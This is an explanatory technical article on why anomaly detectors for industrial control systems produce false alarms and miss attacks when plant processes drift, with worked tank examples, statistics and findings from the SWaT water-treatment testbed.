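# Distribution shift in industrial control systems and why anomaly detectors overfit historical process data

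## Industrial control systems and detectors that learn normal behaviour

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, actuators and supervisory computers that runs a physical process such as water treatment, chemical production or power generation. Official documents classify it as part of operational technology (OT), which also includes building automation and transport systems. An anomaly detector is a program that scores new data from such a system by how far they deviate from learned normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

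These detectors learn from a plant's past data, but plants change. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. If the shift lasts and nobody updates the model, the model goes stale, meaning it no longer describes how the plant runs. Overfitting is a related problem that starts during development, when developers fit a detector so closely to the data or attacks they have that it performs worse on new ones.

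### The control loop

An industrial control system might keep the water in a tank 800 mm deep. A pump fills the tank, and an outlet valve releases water to the next stage. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small computer built for factory conditions. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target level, and sends commands to the actuators, here the pump and the valve. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats.

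The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the same description in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, so that one loop's setpoint depends on a variable in another. The 800 mm setpoint might come from a higher-level loop that follows demand in the town, so a change in demand miles away could change the tank's level without anyone touching the tank.

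The plant operator runs the process from a control room and follows the tank on a screen called the human-machine interface. Operators and engineers also use this interface to change setpoints and controller settings. A central database called the historian stores the readings as time series, which are the process data. For the tank, it might store one row per second with the level, inflow, outflow, pump speed, valve position and setpoint.

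Learned models can be used at several levels of this structure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, mentions small pre-trained models that run on the controllers, models that analyse supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble, and models that work on the data stored in the historian.

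Historical process data is worth learning from because the same physical relations recur throughout it. For example, in a tank with a floor area of one square metre, inflow that exceeds outflow by 10 litres a minute raises the level by 10 mm a minute. The historian holds thousands of instances of that relation, so an algorithm can learn it without anyone specifying it.

### From stored history to an alarm

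The developer first chooses the variables and puts them on a common scale, so that those measured in millimetres and those measured in litres count equally. The developer then chooses a normal period, usually days or weeks, in which the plant had no known faults or attacks. The algorithm fits its model to the data from that period.

What follows is a short chain of calculations, which Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write out in symbols. At time t the model takes recent readings and produces an estimate ŷ(t) of the actual reading y(t). The gap between them is the residual:

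r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

A scoring rule combines the residuals into a single number s(t), and the detector raises an alarm when s(t) exceeds a threshold τ.

With many variables the scoring rule needs some care, because some residuals are always noisy and others hardly ever move. One standard answer is the Mahalanobis distance, which Shi and colleagues use in the form

e(t) = ½ (r(t) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r(t) − μ)

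Here μ is the average residual on normal data and Σ is the covariance, a table of how much each residual varies and how the residuals vary together. A residual of a given size therefore adds more to the score if that variable's residuals normally vary little. For a single variable, the formula reduces to half the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the tank's model forecasts the level one minute ahead, and its residuals on normal data average zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm. A residual of 12 mm is six standard deviations and scores 18, compared with an average of 0.5 on normal data.

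*PhaseNet++* (2026), which presents a detector for data from a research water-treatment plant, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, which the developers keep out of the fitting. If the tank's errors follow a bell curve, this rule puts the limit at about 5.2 mm in either direction. Because the limit is the 99th percentile, one normal reading in a hundred still lies beyond it.

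### The main families

The simplest detector is a fixed limit: sound the alarm if the level leaves the band from 750 to 850 mm. A control chart takes its limits from the mean and spread of a normal period instead. One version, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM, which *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning* (2025) singles out among the statistical methods for control systems, adds up small deviations until they amount to something:

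C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when C(t) > h

Here z(t) is the deviation from the forecast, measured in standard deviations, k is an allowance for ordinary noise and h is the alarm limit. If a leak keeps the tank level 1 mm below the forecast, which is half a standard deviation, a 5.2 mm limit on single readings would rarely catch it. With k = 0.25, the sum grows by about 0.25 a minute and passes h = 5 in about 20 minutes.

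Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which many variables move together. In the tank, for example, pump speed and inflow rise and fall together. PCA scores each set of readings by its distance from these directions, so a fast pump with no inflow gets a high score even though each value is ordinary on its own.

Neural networks extend this to nonlinear relations. A reconstruction network compresses a stretch of readings and rebuilds it. Yan, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Transfer Learning for Anomaly Detection* that a network fitted to normal data rebuilds abnormal data poorly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. A prediction network forecasts upcoming readings and uses the forecast error instead. Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2020) forecast sensor readings this way in *DAICS* and also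 keep a database of actuator states from normal operation.

Families of detectors overlap. Abdelaty and colleagues describe an earlier detector that feeds a neural network's prediction errors into CUSUM limits, and note that an expert might have to retune those limits by hand. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) sorts 11 detectors into classical, neural, dependency and causal families, so the grouping here is one of several in use.

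Unlike detectors that learn normal behaviour, classifiers need examples of attacks. The developer supplies records labelled normal or attack, and an algorithm searches for a rule that separates the two. A random forest does this by combining many decision trees, and a support vector machine by looking for a boundary between the classes in the space of all variables. Neural networks can also learn to separate the classes.

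### Training on normal data only, or on attacks

For what follows, this difference in training data matters more than the choice of algorithm. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers usually build and test an attack-trained classifier. They split a dataset with labelled attacks, say 80 to 20, train on the larger part, classify the rest and compare the results with the labels. They often repeat this with a different part held back each time.

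Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets puts pieces of the same attack in both. A high score then shows that the classifier can recognise an attack it has already seen, but gives little evidence that it will detect a new one. Kus and colleagues argue that such a classifier may have learned signatures, or descriptions of particular attacks, even though its developers claim to have modelled normal behaviour. Because the learned rules are hard to inspect, the only way to check is to test the classifier on a type of attack excluded from both training and tuning.

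A detector trained only on normal data avoids this because it has no attacks to memorise. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that normal operation is also easier to record than a full range of attacks. The detector learns what normal operation looks like, not a boundary between normal and attack. In the tank example, a classifier trained on one intrusion may learn that the valve was open, the pump stopped and the level reading frozen, whereas a normal-only model flags any departure from the usual balance of inflow, outflow and level, including departures nobody has staged.

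Kus and colleagues report that classifiers trained only on normal data generally detect less and raise more false alarms. The method also assumes that the training data contain only normal behaviour. If the data are contaminated by attacks or faults that nobody noticed, the model learns to treat them as normal.

A detector trained only on normal data can still overfit to attacks if its developers choose the threshold, variables or weights by looking at results on the test attacks. *PhaseNet++* fixes its percentile in advance to avoid this. By contrast, Abdelaty and colleagues describe a detector that gives little weight to devices whose normal behaviour is hard to predict. Its developers chose this weighting to improve results on one benchmark, but the detector still misses many of the attacks there.

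### Distribution shift in symbols

Let X stand for the readings at one moment and Y for the true condition of the plant, normal or abnormal. P(X) says how often each combination of readings occurs. P(Y|X) gives the chance that the plant is in an abnormal condition when those readings appear. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) separates two cases:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes after training, and P(Y|X) stays the same.
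- Concept shift: P(X) stays the same, and P(Y|X) changes.

The names for types of drift vary considerably. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(X), and "pure covariate drift" if P(Y|X) stays the same. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) lists "virtual" and "real" drift as other names for changes in P(X) and P(Y|X), respectively. It also defines drift without using labels: a process has drift if there is a nonzero probability that the data distributions at two randomly chosen times differ. This is equivalent to saying that data and time are statistically dependent, so the process has drifted if a row from the historian gives any information about its date.

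Covariate shift can cause false alarms in a detector trained only on normal data, even though the correct label for every reading stays the same. Suppose the developers fitted the tank's model in winter, and summer demand drives the pump at speeds that don't appear in the training data. Those speeds were always acceptable, but the detector scores readings by their distance from past data, so the summer readings look anomalous.

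Concept shift can be harder to detect. For example, if an inspection finds corrosion, engineers might cut the permitted water level from 900 to 820 mm while the water still rises to 850 mm at times. The readings look the same as last year's, but those above 820 mm now count as abnormal. Comparing old readings with new ones cannot reveal this change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which studies network traffic, rates concept drift as harder to observe and more damaging than a change in the data alone.

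The type of shift a plant has can depend on which variables the developer chose. For example, an operator might lower a level setpoint from 800 to 600 mm. If the variables include the setpoint, the combination of a 600 mm setpoint and a 600 mm level is new but never indicated a fault, so only P(X) has changed. If the developer left the setpoint out, P(Y|X) has changed as well, because a level of 600 mm used to indicate a fault and is now normal.

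### What makes a plant drift

Hinder and colleagues trace drift to the observed process, its environment or the sensors. For the tank, the usual causes look roughly like this:

| Change | Effect on the tank's data | Course in time |
|---|---|---|
| New setpoint or product | The level settles at 600 mm, and pump speeds follow | Abrupt |
| Replaced or recalibrated sensor | The same water reads 8 mm higher | Abrupt |
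| Edited control logic | The pump starts earlier at the same level | Abrupt |
| Season | Demand and water temperature change, and pump speeds with them | Recurring |
| Wear | The pump needs more speed for the same inflow | Slow and continuous |
| Maintenance bypass | Water flows round the valve, so valve position no longer indicates outflow | Abrupt, often temporary |

Abdelaty and colleagues also list firmware updates, noisy communication links and new or removed devices, and they mention the standby pump, which stays off until the main pump fails. If the training period contains no such failure, the standby pump's first proper run will look like an anomaly.

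Another of their examples, a bigger tank, shows that a small change can cause false alarms. The new tank has twice the floor area, two square metres, and the pump adds 20 litres a minute more than the valve lets out. The old model forecasts a rise of 20 mm a minute, but the water rises by only 10. The error is five standard deviations and the score is 12.5, so the detector passes its threshold every time the tank fills at that rate, by a wide margin, even though the tank is working perfectly.

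### Changes that nobody reports

If the detector's maintainers hear of the new tank, they can collect fresh data and refit the detector. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) makes the general point that where a plant directly monitors changes to its process parameters, those changes can trigger retraining. The difficult case is an unreported change to equipment, settings or control logic, meaning one that the plant operators or the detector's maintainers were not told about.

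Often the control room knows about a change, such as a lowered setpoint, but the analyst who maintains the detector, perhaps at a vendor in another city, does not. In other cases the control room doesn't know either. NIST gives the examples of an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint and an engineer who edits the live system, thinking it is the development copy. Vendors and system integrators may also log in remotely to do maintenance. Plants are supposed to catch these changes through management of change, the procedure for reviewing, approving, recording and announcing them. However, NIST lists weak configuration management among the vulnerabilities of these systems, and a plant with this weakness may not know which configuration versions it is running.

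Attackers also threaten these systems, and they have good reason to hide what they do. NIST's list of threats includes unauthorised edits to controller logic, altered alarm thresholds and false reports to operators. In 2000, a man whom the local government in Maroochy Shire, Australia, had turned down for a job reportedly broke into the sewage controls by radio as many as 46 times. He altered the data for particular pumping stations and released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks.

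In the tank's record, an intruder who raises the setpoint to 870 mm may leave much the same trace as an engineer who does it for a good reason. If the intruder also fakes the level signal, the screen shows a steady 800 mm, and the only remaining clue is that more water enters the tank than leaves it. Shi and colleagues treat persistently high scores as grounds for testing an updated model of normal behaviour, not as proof that the change was benign, because a long attack raises the same statistic.

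## Why a changed process causes false alarms and missed attacks

A second example is a tank whose controller holds the level at a setpoint of 500 mm. The historian stores one level reading a minute. The readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 500 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm, and each is independent of the one before. The anomaly detector is a control chart on the level alone, with limits three standard deviations from the mean, so it raises an alarm below 470 mm or above 530 mm. By chance, 0.27% of normal readings fall outside these limits, so 1,440 readings a day produce about 4 false alarms.

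### A setpoint 15 mm higher

Now someone raises the setpoint to 515 mm without telling the people who maintain the detector. The readings scatter as much as before, but around 515 mm, so the upper limit is only 1.5 standard deviations away. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, gives the probability that a reading stays inside the limits after the mean has moved by δ standard deviations:

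P(δ) = Φ(δ + 3) − Φ(δ − 3)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For δ = 1.5 the result is 0.933, so 6.7% of readings now raise an alarm even though the tank is working as intended. That is about 96 false alarms a day.

Next, an attacker lowers the level by 30 mm. Before the setpoint change, this attack would have moved the mean to 470 mm, the lower limit, and half of all readings would have raised an alarm. After the change, it moves the mean from 515 to 485 mm. That is 1.5 standard deviations below the old centre, and the formula gives the same alarm rate for −1.5 as for 1.5. The detector therefore alarms on 6.7% of readings both before and during the attack, so the alarm rate no longer distinguishes the attack from normal operation.

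The exact tie occurs only because 30 mm is twice 15 mm, and other attack sizes can be harder to detect. The stale detector is weak against attacks that push the process back towards its old normal state. An attack that lowers the level by only 15 mm brings it back to 500 mm, and the alarms fall from 96 a day to 4, as if a fault had cleared up. By contrast, an attack that raises the level by 30 mm sets off an alarm on 93% of readings.

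A careful plant operator might still notice that the alarms have switched from the upper limit to the lower one, but many detectors discard the direction of the error. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, squares the residuals, so a reading 20 mm too high gets the same score as one 20 mm too low.

The maintainers could respond to the 96 alarms by widening the band or by moving it:

| Alarm band | Alarms in normal running at 515 mm | Alarms during the attack, at 485 mm |
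|---|---|---|
| Old band, 470 to 530 mm | 6.7% of readings | 6.7% |
| Widened, 457.2 to 542.8 mm | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Recentred, 485 to 545 mm | 0.27% | 50% |

If readings are independent, the average wait for the first alarm is 1/(1 − P) readings, where P is the chance that a reading stays inside the band. On average, the attack sets off an alarm after 2 minutes with the recentred band and after 370 minutes, a little over six hours, with the widened band. The average wait for a false alarm is also 370 minutes.

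Widening the band is tempting because it stops the false alarms without anyone having to find out what caused them. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, point out that not every detectable change matters in practice, and that a process with plenty of room inside its tolerances can have wider limits. Widening would therefore suit the tank if a 30 mm drop were harmless. If it isn't, the maintainers have to recentre the band, which requires knowing that 515 mm is the intended level.

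### What correlated readings change

A real tank's level can't jump to an unrelated value every minute, so each reading resembles the last. This correlation affects the example in several ways.

If the maintainers know the true standard deviation, the share of readings outside the band is still 0.27% before the setpoint change and 6.7% after it. But the alarms come in clusters, because a level that crosses the limit tends to stay beyond it for a while. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A model-free Shewhart individuals control chart for autocorrelated data*, simulated readings with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. A chart with three-sigma limits went 557 readings on average before its first false alarm, compared with 370 for independent readings. After a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the size of the tank's setpoint change, the chart took about 36 readings to raise an alarm,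 compared with 15 for independent readings.

Correlation therefore makes false alarms less frequent but also delays real ones. To see which effect is larger, Wieringa tightened the limits until false alarms came as often as they do with independent readings. The chart then detected shifts almost as fast as it does with independent readings at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, but considerably more slowly at 0.9.

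A larger problem arises when the maintainers estimate the standard deviation from a short record, because neighbouring readings are too similar to show how much the level varies over a day. With a correlation of 0.8, ten consecutive readings from the tank give, on average, only about half the true variance, or a standard deviation near 7 mm. Even if the maintainers get the centre right, their band then runs from about 479 to 521 mm and produces roughly 50 false alarms a day before anything in the plant has changed. Ma and colleagues warn of this effect, noting that the usual limits work well if the estimate comes from a long series, but that people who ignore correlation rarely use one.

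Regular machine cycles can also cause false alarms. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) study compressors whose vibration rises and falls in every cycle, so the acceptable range depends on the point in the cycle. They explain that their earlier detector, which treated readings as independent, can mistake these natural oscillations for anomalies.

The 0.27% figure also assumes that the readings follow a bell curve. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that for a stable process with any distribution, the only guarantee is that no more than about 11% of readings fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. For the tank, that would be up to 160 readings a day.

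### Why rare attacks make false alarms costly

Suppose the maintainers improve on the three-sigma chart by getting the false-alarm rate down to 0.1%. At one reading a minute, or 525,600 a year, the detector still raises about 526 false alarms a year. The plant might suffer one attack in that time, or none. If there is one attack and it triggers one alarm, about 1 alarm in 527 is real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about office computer networks. He used Bayes' theorem to find the probability that an alarm indicates an intrusion:

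P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Here I means that a record belongs to an intrusion, and A means that it raises an alarm. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so P(I) is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only about two thirds of alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% are at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A better detection rate can't make up for this, because P(A | I) can't exceed 1, while the false-alarm rate applies to nearly all records.

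Axelsson said his inputs were assumptions, and two intrusions a day is far more than a water plant would expect. The result gets worse when attacks are rarer. If the tank were attacked once a year and the detector raised one alarm for that attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 2 in a million for half of the alarms to be real. The stale detector has a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, which means about 35,000 false alarms a year.

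Waiting for two consecutive readings outside the band before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but much less when readings are correlated. With independent readings and a 0.1% rate, it would cut the tank's 526 false alarms to about one every two years. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.8, a second out-of-band reading follows the first about a quarter of the time, which leaves more than 120 such pairs a year.

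Axelsson thought that if most alarms were false, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore all of them. He cited burglars' lore that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms. An attacker who knew that a plant had just changed its process would have the same reason to strike before anyone updated the detector.

### Three routes to overfitting

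In the cases so far, the detector was accurate when its developers built it, and the plant changed afterward. Overfitting can make a detector inaccurate from the start, and it can happen in three ways.

A classifier can memorise its training attacks, as Kus and colleagues argued. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) measured how much two such classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine, depend on the number of attack examples. They used a dataset from a miniature gas pipeline, with about 60,000 attack samples of 35 types, and split it at random into training and test data. They kept the normal training data fixed and varied the number of attack samples. With all of the roughly 48,000 attack samples in the training part, the random forest flagged 98.7% of the attack samples in the test part (a recall of 0.987).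 With 5,000, its recall was about 0.44. The support vector machine showed a similar trend.

The number of examples the random forest needed depended heavily on the type of attack. One attack used a command code that never appears in the pipeline's normal traffic, and the classifer needed only three examples to detect it reliably. Another falsified sensor readings, and recall for it kept rising as the training data grew. Wolsing and colleagues take this steady rise as a sign of overfitting, but class imbalance could also explain it. They removed attack samples and kept all the normal ones, which reduced attacks from 22% of the training data to about 3%, and a classifier trained on such unbalanced data tends to label more samples as normal. Experiments with held-out attacks are a more direct test of overfitting, and they also show large drops in detection.

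A detector trained only on normal data can overfit to the period its data came from. Wolsing and colleagues note that the training data must cover all of the plant's genuine behaviour. They describe a simple detector that records each sensor's lowest and highest values during training and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside that range, plus a margin. If the plant makes two products and the training data covers only one, this detector will treat the other as an anomaly.

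Ma and colleagues used about six days of readings from a distillation column in a Chinese chemical plant. Halfway through, the column's pressure drifted into a second operating mode while its liquid level stayed the same. They set their chart's limits using the first half of the data, and the chart raised alarms on the pressure in the second half. They count these alarms as correct detections, but the same alarms would have been false if the second mode had been planned.

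Operating modes missing from the training data and later changes to the process produce the same symptom but need different fixes. A longer training period helps if the mode already existed and the data happened to miss it, but old data cannot include a setpoint that nobody had used yet. A change in the mix of modes does not always cause trouble. A detector that has correctly learned the modes for two products does not raise many false alarms when the plant starts to make more of one.

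Training on more operating modes can make some attacks harder to detect if the model uses a single band for all of them. Suppose the tank spent half its training period at 500 mm and half at 515 mm. The pooled readings have a mean of 507.5 mm and a standard deviation of 12.5 mm, so the three-sigma band runs from 470 to 545 mm. False alarms are rare at either setpoint, but an attack that lowers the level from 515 to 485 mm raises an alarm on only 6.7% of readings, compared with 50% for a band centred on 515 mm. To restore the 50% rate, the detector needs a separate band for each mode and a way to identify which mode the plant is in.

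Finally, developers can tune the detector's settings on the test attacks. Suppose that every test attack on the original tank lowers the level from 500 to 470 mm. A developer notices that the upper limit never catches anything, removes it and raises the lower limit to 472.2 mm. The false-alarm rate stays at 0.27% and the published detection rate for the test attacks rises from 50% to 59%, but the detector can no longer detect an attack that makes the tank overflow.

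No attack entered the training data in that example. The fitted model, here the mean and standard deviation, is a function of the normal data alone:

θ = F(N)

Let θ be everything a normal-only model learns from the normal data N. Replacing every attack in the collection with a different one leaves θ unchanged, so the model cannot memorise attacks. But the detector also includes the chosen variables and the threshold, and these depend on the attacks if the developer tries several options and keeps whichever scores best on the test attacks.

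*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes detectors trained only on normal data as immune to changes in attack behaviour but more vulnerable to shifts in normal behaviour. The immunity holds for the fitted model, but it holds for the whole detector only if nobody tuned it on attacks. Wolsing and colleagues suspect that researchers often tune their settings on a dataset's attacks, which a real plant could not do because it has hardly any attacks to tune on. In 1999 Axelsson raised a similar objection to a set of intrusion-detection trials. He argued that the entrants' low false-alarm rates had not been properly tested, because their training data was very similar to the data in the final test.

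### When a change and an attack produce the same readings

A plant operator and an intruder who each raise the tank's setpoint to 515 mm can produce the same readings. The detector then gives both events the same score, so it must alarm on both or on neither. Using a larger model or a longer history doesn't change this.

The same point in terms of odds is:

P(attack | x) / P(change | x) = [P(x | attack) / P(x | change)] × [P(attack) / P(change)]

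where x stands for the readings. If the readings are equally likely under both explanations, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds after seeing the data are the same as the odds before. Suppose the plant has 50 unreported changes a year that produce such readings, and one attack that does. Then the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of a harmless change, however closely anyone studies the data. An analyst who dismisses every such alarm will be right 50 times out of 51, and the attacker benefits from that record.

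Han and colleagues, who work mainly with network traffic and computer logs, reached much the same conclusion. They argue that a classifier trained on several known classes can treat a sample that fits none of them as drift, but an anomaly detector has learned only one class, so a sample outside it could be a new kind of normal behavior or a real attack. They conclude that people have to label some of the new samples, and they designed their method to keep that number small.

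Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, call the problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity" and consider it inherent wherever drift and anomalies occur together. An anomaly that recurs regularly can look like the start of a new normal pattern. They nevertheless try to separate the two by how often an unfamiliar pattern appears within a recent period. This is reasonable for two of their examples, heartbeats and rainfall, where many anomalies are brief. The method would not help with the tank, because a raised setpoint and a lasting attack both show up in every reading.

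*METANOIA* (2025), a paper on intrusion detection in computer logs, points out that it is circular to let a detector update itself on new data after filtering out the attacks. A system that could already tell which of the new data were malicious would not need the detection step that follows.

This argument holds only if the change and the attack produce the same readings, and it doesn't show how often they do.

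### Mass balance as a test

Someone who thinks it seldom happens can point to physics. Water that enters a tank either leaves it or raises the level. For a tank with floor area a, level h, inflow q_in and outflow q_out, the imbalance over one time step Δt is

b(t) = a [h(t) − h(t−1)] − [q_in(t) − q_out(t)] Δt

and it should stay near zero whatever the setpoint. Let the floor area be one square metre, so that one litre is one millimetre of level. When the setpoint rises to 515 mm, the pump adds 15 litres more than the valve lets out, the level rises by 15 mm, and the balance holds throughout. A detector that scored b(t) instead of the level would have raised none of the extra alarms that followed the setpoint change.

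If an intruder drains 30 litres while feeding the control room a steady level signal, the flow meters register a loss of 30 litres but the level reading does not move, so the imbalance is 30 litres. This check distinguishes the attack from the setpoint change, even if nobody reported the setpoint change. The argument from identical readings doesn't apply because the readings differ once the detector takes the flows into account.

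Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tested a detector of this general kind on data from two research plants, SWaT for water treatment and WADI for water distribution. An algorithm fits linear equations that link the control inputs and sensor readings during attack-free operation. The detector forecasts each reading from these equations, collects the residuals of the last 60 time steps and computes a score for how far their distribution is from that of normal operation. The score depends on both the average residuals and how the residuals of different sensors vary together, so an attack that keeps every sensor's average at its expected value can still raise the score if it disrupts the relations between sensors.

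On SWaT, the detector reached an F1-score of 0.832, a measure that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The best of four other detectors scored 0.825. During one long attack on a water level, the detector raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, while the next-best detector took 88 seconds. Its recall was 0.766 on SWaT and 0.505 on WADI, so it missed about half the attack data on WADI. Kreso and colleagues set the alarm threshold on attack-free data, but they compared window lengths by F1-score, which requires labelled attacks. The score varied by up to 5% between window lengths, more than the gap to the next-best detector, so the lead in F1-score is weak evidence that the detector is better.

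Mass balance holds at any level, but the linear equations that Kreso and colleagues fitted to past data describe the plant near the conditions in which it was running at the time. Such learned relations can become outdated, just as learned levels can, and Kreso and colleagues concede that a severe change of operating mode may cause temporary false alarms.

Mass balance itself depends on correct figures for the tank and its meters. If the outflow meter reads 0.1 litres a minute too low, the accumulated imbalance reaches 144 litres in a day, nearly five times what the intruder drained. The maintainers therefore have to allow for slow meter errors, and an attacker who drains the tank slowly enough can hide within the same allowance. Legitimate work can break the balance too:

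| Event | Mass balance in the readings |
|---|---|
| Plant operator raises the setpoint | Holds |
| Intruder drains the tank and freezes the level signal | Fails |
| Intruder falsifies the level and both flows consistently | Holds |
| Maintenance crew opens a bypass with no flow meter | Fails |
| Engineers install a tank with twice the floor area | Fails until someone corrects the area |
| Intruder raises the setpoint | Holds |

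The physical check resolves many of the ambiguous events. It works best against an intruder who falsifies some but not all of the sensors, and it eliminates false alarms from ordinary setpoint changes. But an unmetered bypass still looks like water theft, and an attacker who controls every relevant sensor can make the false readings balance.

An intruder who issues a valid command is even harder to catch, because no signal is false and the water follows the same physical law as it would after an operator's command. Adding the setpoint to the detector's variables doesn't help either, since the level follows the setpoint just as closely whoever chose it. The difference is that nobody at the plant authorised the intruder's command, and if that is recorded anywhere, it is in the plant's change records.

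## Measured changes in normal data: water testbeds and network timing

The examples so far used invented tanks, but researchers have measured real changes in normal data on testbeds, which are small working plants built for experiments.

### The SWaT testbed

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a testbed at iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre of the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It filters 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute, according to Goh, Adepu and colleagues in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. Kaspersky, a security company, lists the testbed's six stages on its page *SWaT testbed*: raw water intake, chemical disinfection, ultrafiltration, dechlorination with ultraviolet lamps, reverse osmosis, and cleaning of the ultrafiltration membrane.

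The best-known recording dates from December 2015. For 11 days the historian stored readings from 25 sensors and the states of 26 actuators every second. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers attacked it during the other four. iTrust, the owner, counts 41 attacks in its notes, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, while Abdelaty and colleagues count 36. Developers usually train a detector on the seven normal days and test it on the other four. The plant also ran normally between attacks, so comparing those periods with the training week can show whether normal operation changed.

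Even the start of the training week may not be normal data. Recording began while a storage tank was draining, so the level reading changed for 30 minutes with no recorded inflow or outflow to account for it. iTrust regards this as maintenance outside normal operation and in 2018 released a second version of the dataset without those 30 minutes. A detector trained on the first version learns from data in which the mass balance fails.

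### Devices that changed without an attack

Abdelaty and colleagues found several devices whose normal behaviour differed between the training and test periods. A standby pump, P102, stayed in one state for the whole training week but entered a second state during the test days. A conductivity sensor, AIT201, read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in training and between 168 and 267 in the test days. The lowest test reading is 83 units below the training minimum, a gap about four times the width of the training range.

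Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, also found a large change in AIT201. The level in the first tank had almost the same distribution in both periods, but many other variables differed greatly. Kravchik and Shabtai expected these differences to cause many false alarms.

The attacks may have caused some of the difference. In one attack, the intruder froze the first tank's level reading at 700 mm and kept a pump drawing water out for 20 minutes. The plant then took a long time to return to its usual cycle, but this recovery is labelled normal because the attack was over. *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* (Turrin, Erba and colleagues, 2020) suggests that dataset owners either reset the plant after each attack or label the recovery as unstable.

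### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Comparing the lowest and highest readings ignores everything in between. Both of these groups therefore used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares whole distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of readings at or below x in one recording, F₂(x) is the corresponding share in the other, and D is the largest gap between them at any x. D ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

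Suppose a tank's level readings are 490, 495, 500, 505 and 510 mm before a setpoint change and 500, 505, 510, 515 and 520 mm after it. Two of the five earlier readings and none of the later ones are at or below 495 mm, so the gap between the two fractions is 0.4. Three earlier readings and one later reading are at or below 500 mm, which also gives a gap of 0.4. No other level gives a larger gap, so D = 0.4.

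For two bell curves with the same spread and means δ standard deviations apart, D = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. Raising the tank's setpoint from 500 mm to 515 mm, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, gives D = 0.55. A 5 mm shift gives about 0.20.

Software usually reports D with a p-value, the probability of getting a D at least that large if both recordings came from the same distribution and every reading was independent. With 500,000 readings in one recording and 400,000 in the other, roughly the size of the SWaT data, any D above about 0.003 has a p-value below 0.05. In the 500 mm tank, a shift of less than a tenth of a millimetre would be enough to produce a D that large. A small p-value therefore doesn't show that a change is large enough to matter.

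A difference between two recordings may not show that the process changed, because readings taken one second apart are far from independent. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.999, half a million of them estimate the average about as precisely as 250 independent readings would. Two recordings of an unchanged process can therefore easily differ by D = 0.1 by chance. The standard formula would still give a p-value of practically zero, because it assumes that all 900,000 readings are independent.

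D can also be misleadingly large when a sensor's readings hardly vary. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1 mm and shift by 3 mm, D is 0.87, higher than the tank's 0.55 for a 15 mm shift. Kravchik and Shabtai had this problem with a sensor whose readings had shifted only slightly, so they measured the area between the two curves instead. If a distribution shifts without changing shape, that area equals the size of the shift.

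### How many sensors kept their distribution

Turrin and colleagues removed the attack rows and compared the remaining readings for each sensor. They counted a sensor as unchanged if D was below 0.20 and the p-value was above 0.05. They also tested WADI, iTrust's water-distribution testbed, and BATADAL, a simulated water network.

| Recordings compared | Unchanged sensors |
|---|---|
| SWaT, training week and test days, 2015 | 6 of 25 |
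| SWaT, normal operation in 2015 and 2017 | 2 of 25 |
| SWaT, normal operation in 2015 and 2020 | 0 of 25 |
| WADI, training and test days | 69 of 84 |
| BATADAL, training and test data | 30 of 31 |

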